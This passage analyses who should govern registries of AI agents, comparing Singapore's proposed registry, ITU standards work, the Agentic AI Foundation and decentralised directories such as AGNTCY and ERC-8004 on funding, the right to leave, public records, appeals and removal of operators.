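Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, discuss making registration a condition of taking part in the economy. They list the governance of the registry as an open question. That question would be urgent, because a business could lose much of its trade if the registry refused its agent.

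The state could capture such a registry and refuse to register a critic's agents, or use the record of lookups to learn who does business with whom. The industry could capture it less visibly. GoDaddy and Infoblox sell domain services, Google makes agents, and Google and Cloudflare are two of the AAIF's eight platinum members. IMDA is asking these companies whether their own technology would work, so it needs advice from people with less at stake.

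Singapore's plan for blocking websites suggests how an appeal might work. From 2027 a state service will block known phishing and malware sites for users in the country, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore refreshes cyber strategy with new national tool to block malware* (2026). The owner of a blocked site can ask for reconsideration and then appeal. That is a better start than the American seizures of domain names, which gave owners no clear way to challenge a mistake. But the law behind the service also covers illegal gambling and moneylending, so the government could later want to block more than malware.

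Lau counters that Singapore will build on existing infrastructure and international standards. Tin also wants the registry to work with other countries' systems. A supplier in France could then register at home and still trade with Singapore, though the payment agent would have to decide which governments' registries to trust.

Some of this work has reached the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in which governments vote. *Global Interoperability for Trust Management of Digital Identity for Humans and Agents* (Williams, 2026) lists 16 of 18 ITU drafts under topics such as digital credentials, ledgers and agent registries. An ITU standard would give smaller countries a say they don't have in the AAIF. It would also give a say to governments that want to monitor or restrict their citizens' agents.

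### No central operator

AGNTCY, a project that Cisco started, spreads its directory over many computers. Singh and colleagues describe it in their survey, which three Cisco employees helped write. The supplier would use it like this:

1. It describes its invoicing agent in a standard format and signs the description. A hash of the file becomes the file's identifier.
2. The directories share an index that links skills, such as invoicing, to these hashes, and each hash to the servers that hold a copy.
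3. The payment agent gets the file from any of those servers and recalculates the hash. If anyone has changed the file, the hash won't match.

No single company can alter the supplier's record undetected or delete every copy. If one server drops the record, another can supply it. There is also no single head office that a court or a buyer could go to.

Those who run the less visible parts of the system still have some power. AGNTCY uses the Sigstore service to show who signed a record, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that this brings back a partly central root of trust. Directories can also run in a secure mode that admits only approved computers. That keeps out attackers, but whoever maintains a widely used list of approved directories could exclude a competitor. The people who define the skill categories can influence which agents appear in a search.

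Singh and colleagues suggest reducing reliance on Sigstore by recording signatures on a blockchain through ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard. The standard represents each agent as a token that links to a description of the agent. Whoever holds the token's secret key controls the entry, so no registry operator can raise the supplier's renewal fee.

The same feature makes mistakes hard to correct. A thief can register an agent under the supplier's trading name, because the token proves only that he controls a key. If he steals the supplier's key, he can transfer the token to himself, and no administrator can give it back. He could also buy a token from an honest owner and exploit the agent's good record.

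The companies most likely to capture a blockchain registry are those that read the ledger on other people's behalf. Most people won't run the software themselves but will query a wallet or search service, which can hide an agent without touching its token. Anyone who can upgrade the registry's code would also be a target for capture. The best defence is that the data is public, so a competitor can build a new search service from the same ledger. This gives the owner of a payment agent a stronger right of exit than a .com owner has, if the agent's software lets its owner switch services.

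### The five arrangements compared

Independent funding means the operator doesn't depend on companies with a stake in its decisions. The right to leave means a supplier or client can switch without losing its name or customers. "Undocumented" means the documents cited here give no written rule for that check.

| | Independent funding | Right to leave | Public record | Appeal | Outside power to remove the operator |
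|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NANDA registries | Undocumented | Clients can switch, but registries don't exchange records | Registries should publish how they check entries. Logs are future work | Registries should handle disputes. Procedure undocumented | Undocumented |
| Domain system (ANS and .agent) | No. Sales of names and certificates, and donations for the .agent application | Owners can change registrar, but lose the name if they leave its TLD | ANS has a public log. The .agent plan promises public records | Yes for domain names. Undocumented for ANS registrations | ICANN can end contracts for breaches. Undocumented for ANS registration authorities |
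| Agentic AI Foundation | No. Membership fees buy board seats | Anyone can copy the code, but a rival would struggle to win users | Charter and specifications are public | Undocumented | None for the wider community |
| Singapore's proposed registry | Undocumented | Undocumented, though Tin wants links to other countries' systems | Proposed. Anyone could check an agent | Undocumented for agents. Planned for blocked websites | Parliament could change the law. Foreign users have no vote |
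| No central operator | Undocumented for directories. Users pay blockchain fees | Yes, if client software allows it | Yes for blockchain entries | Undocumented for directories. None built into a blockchain | No single operator. Undocumented for those who approve directories or upgrade code |
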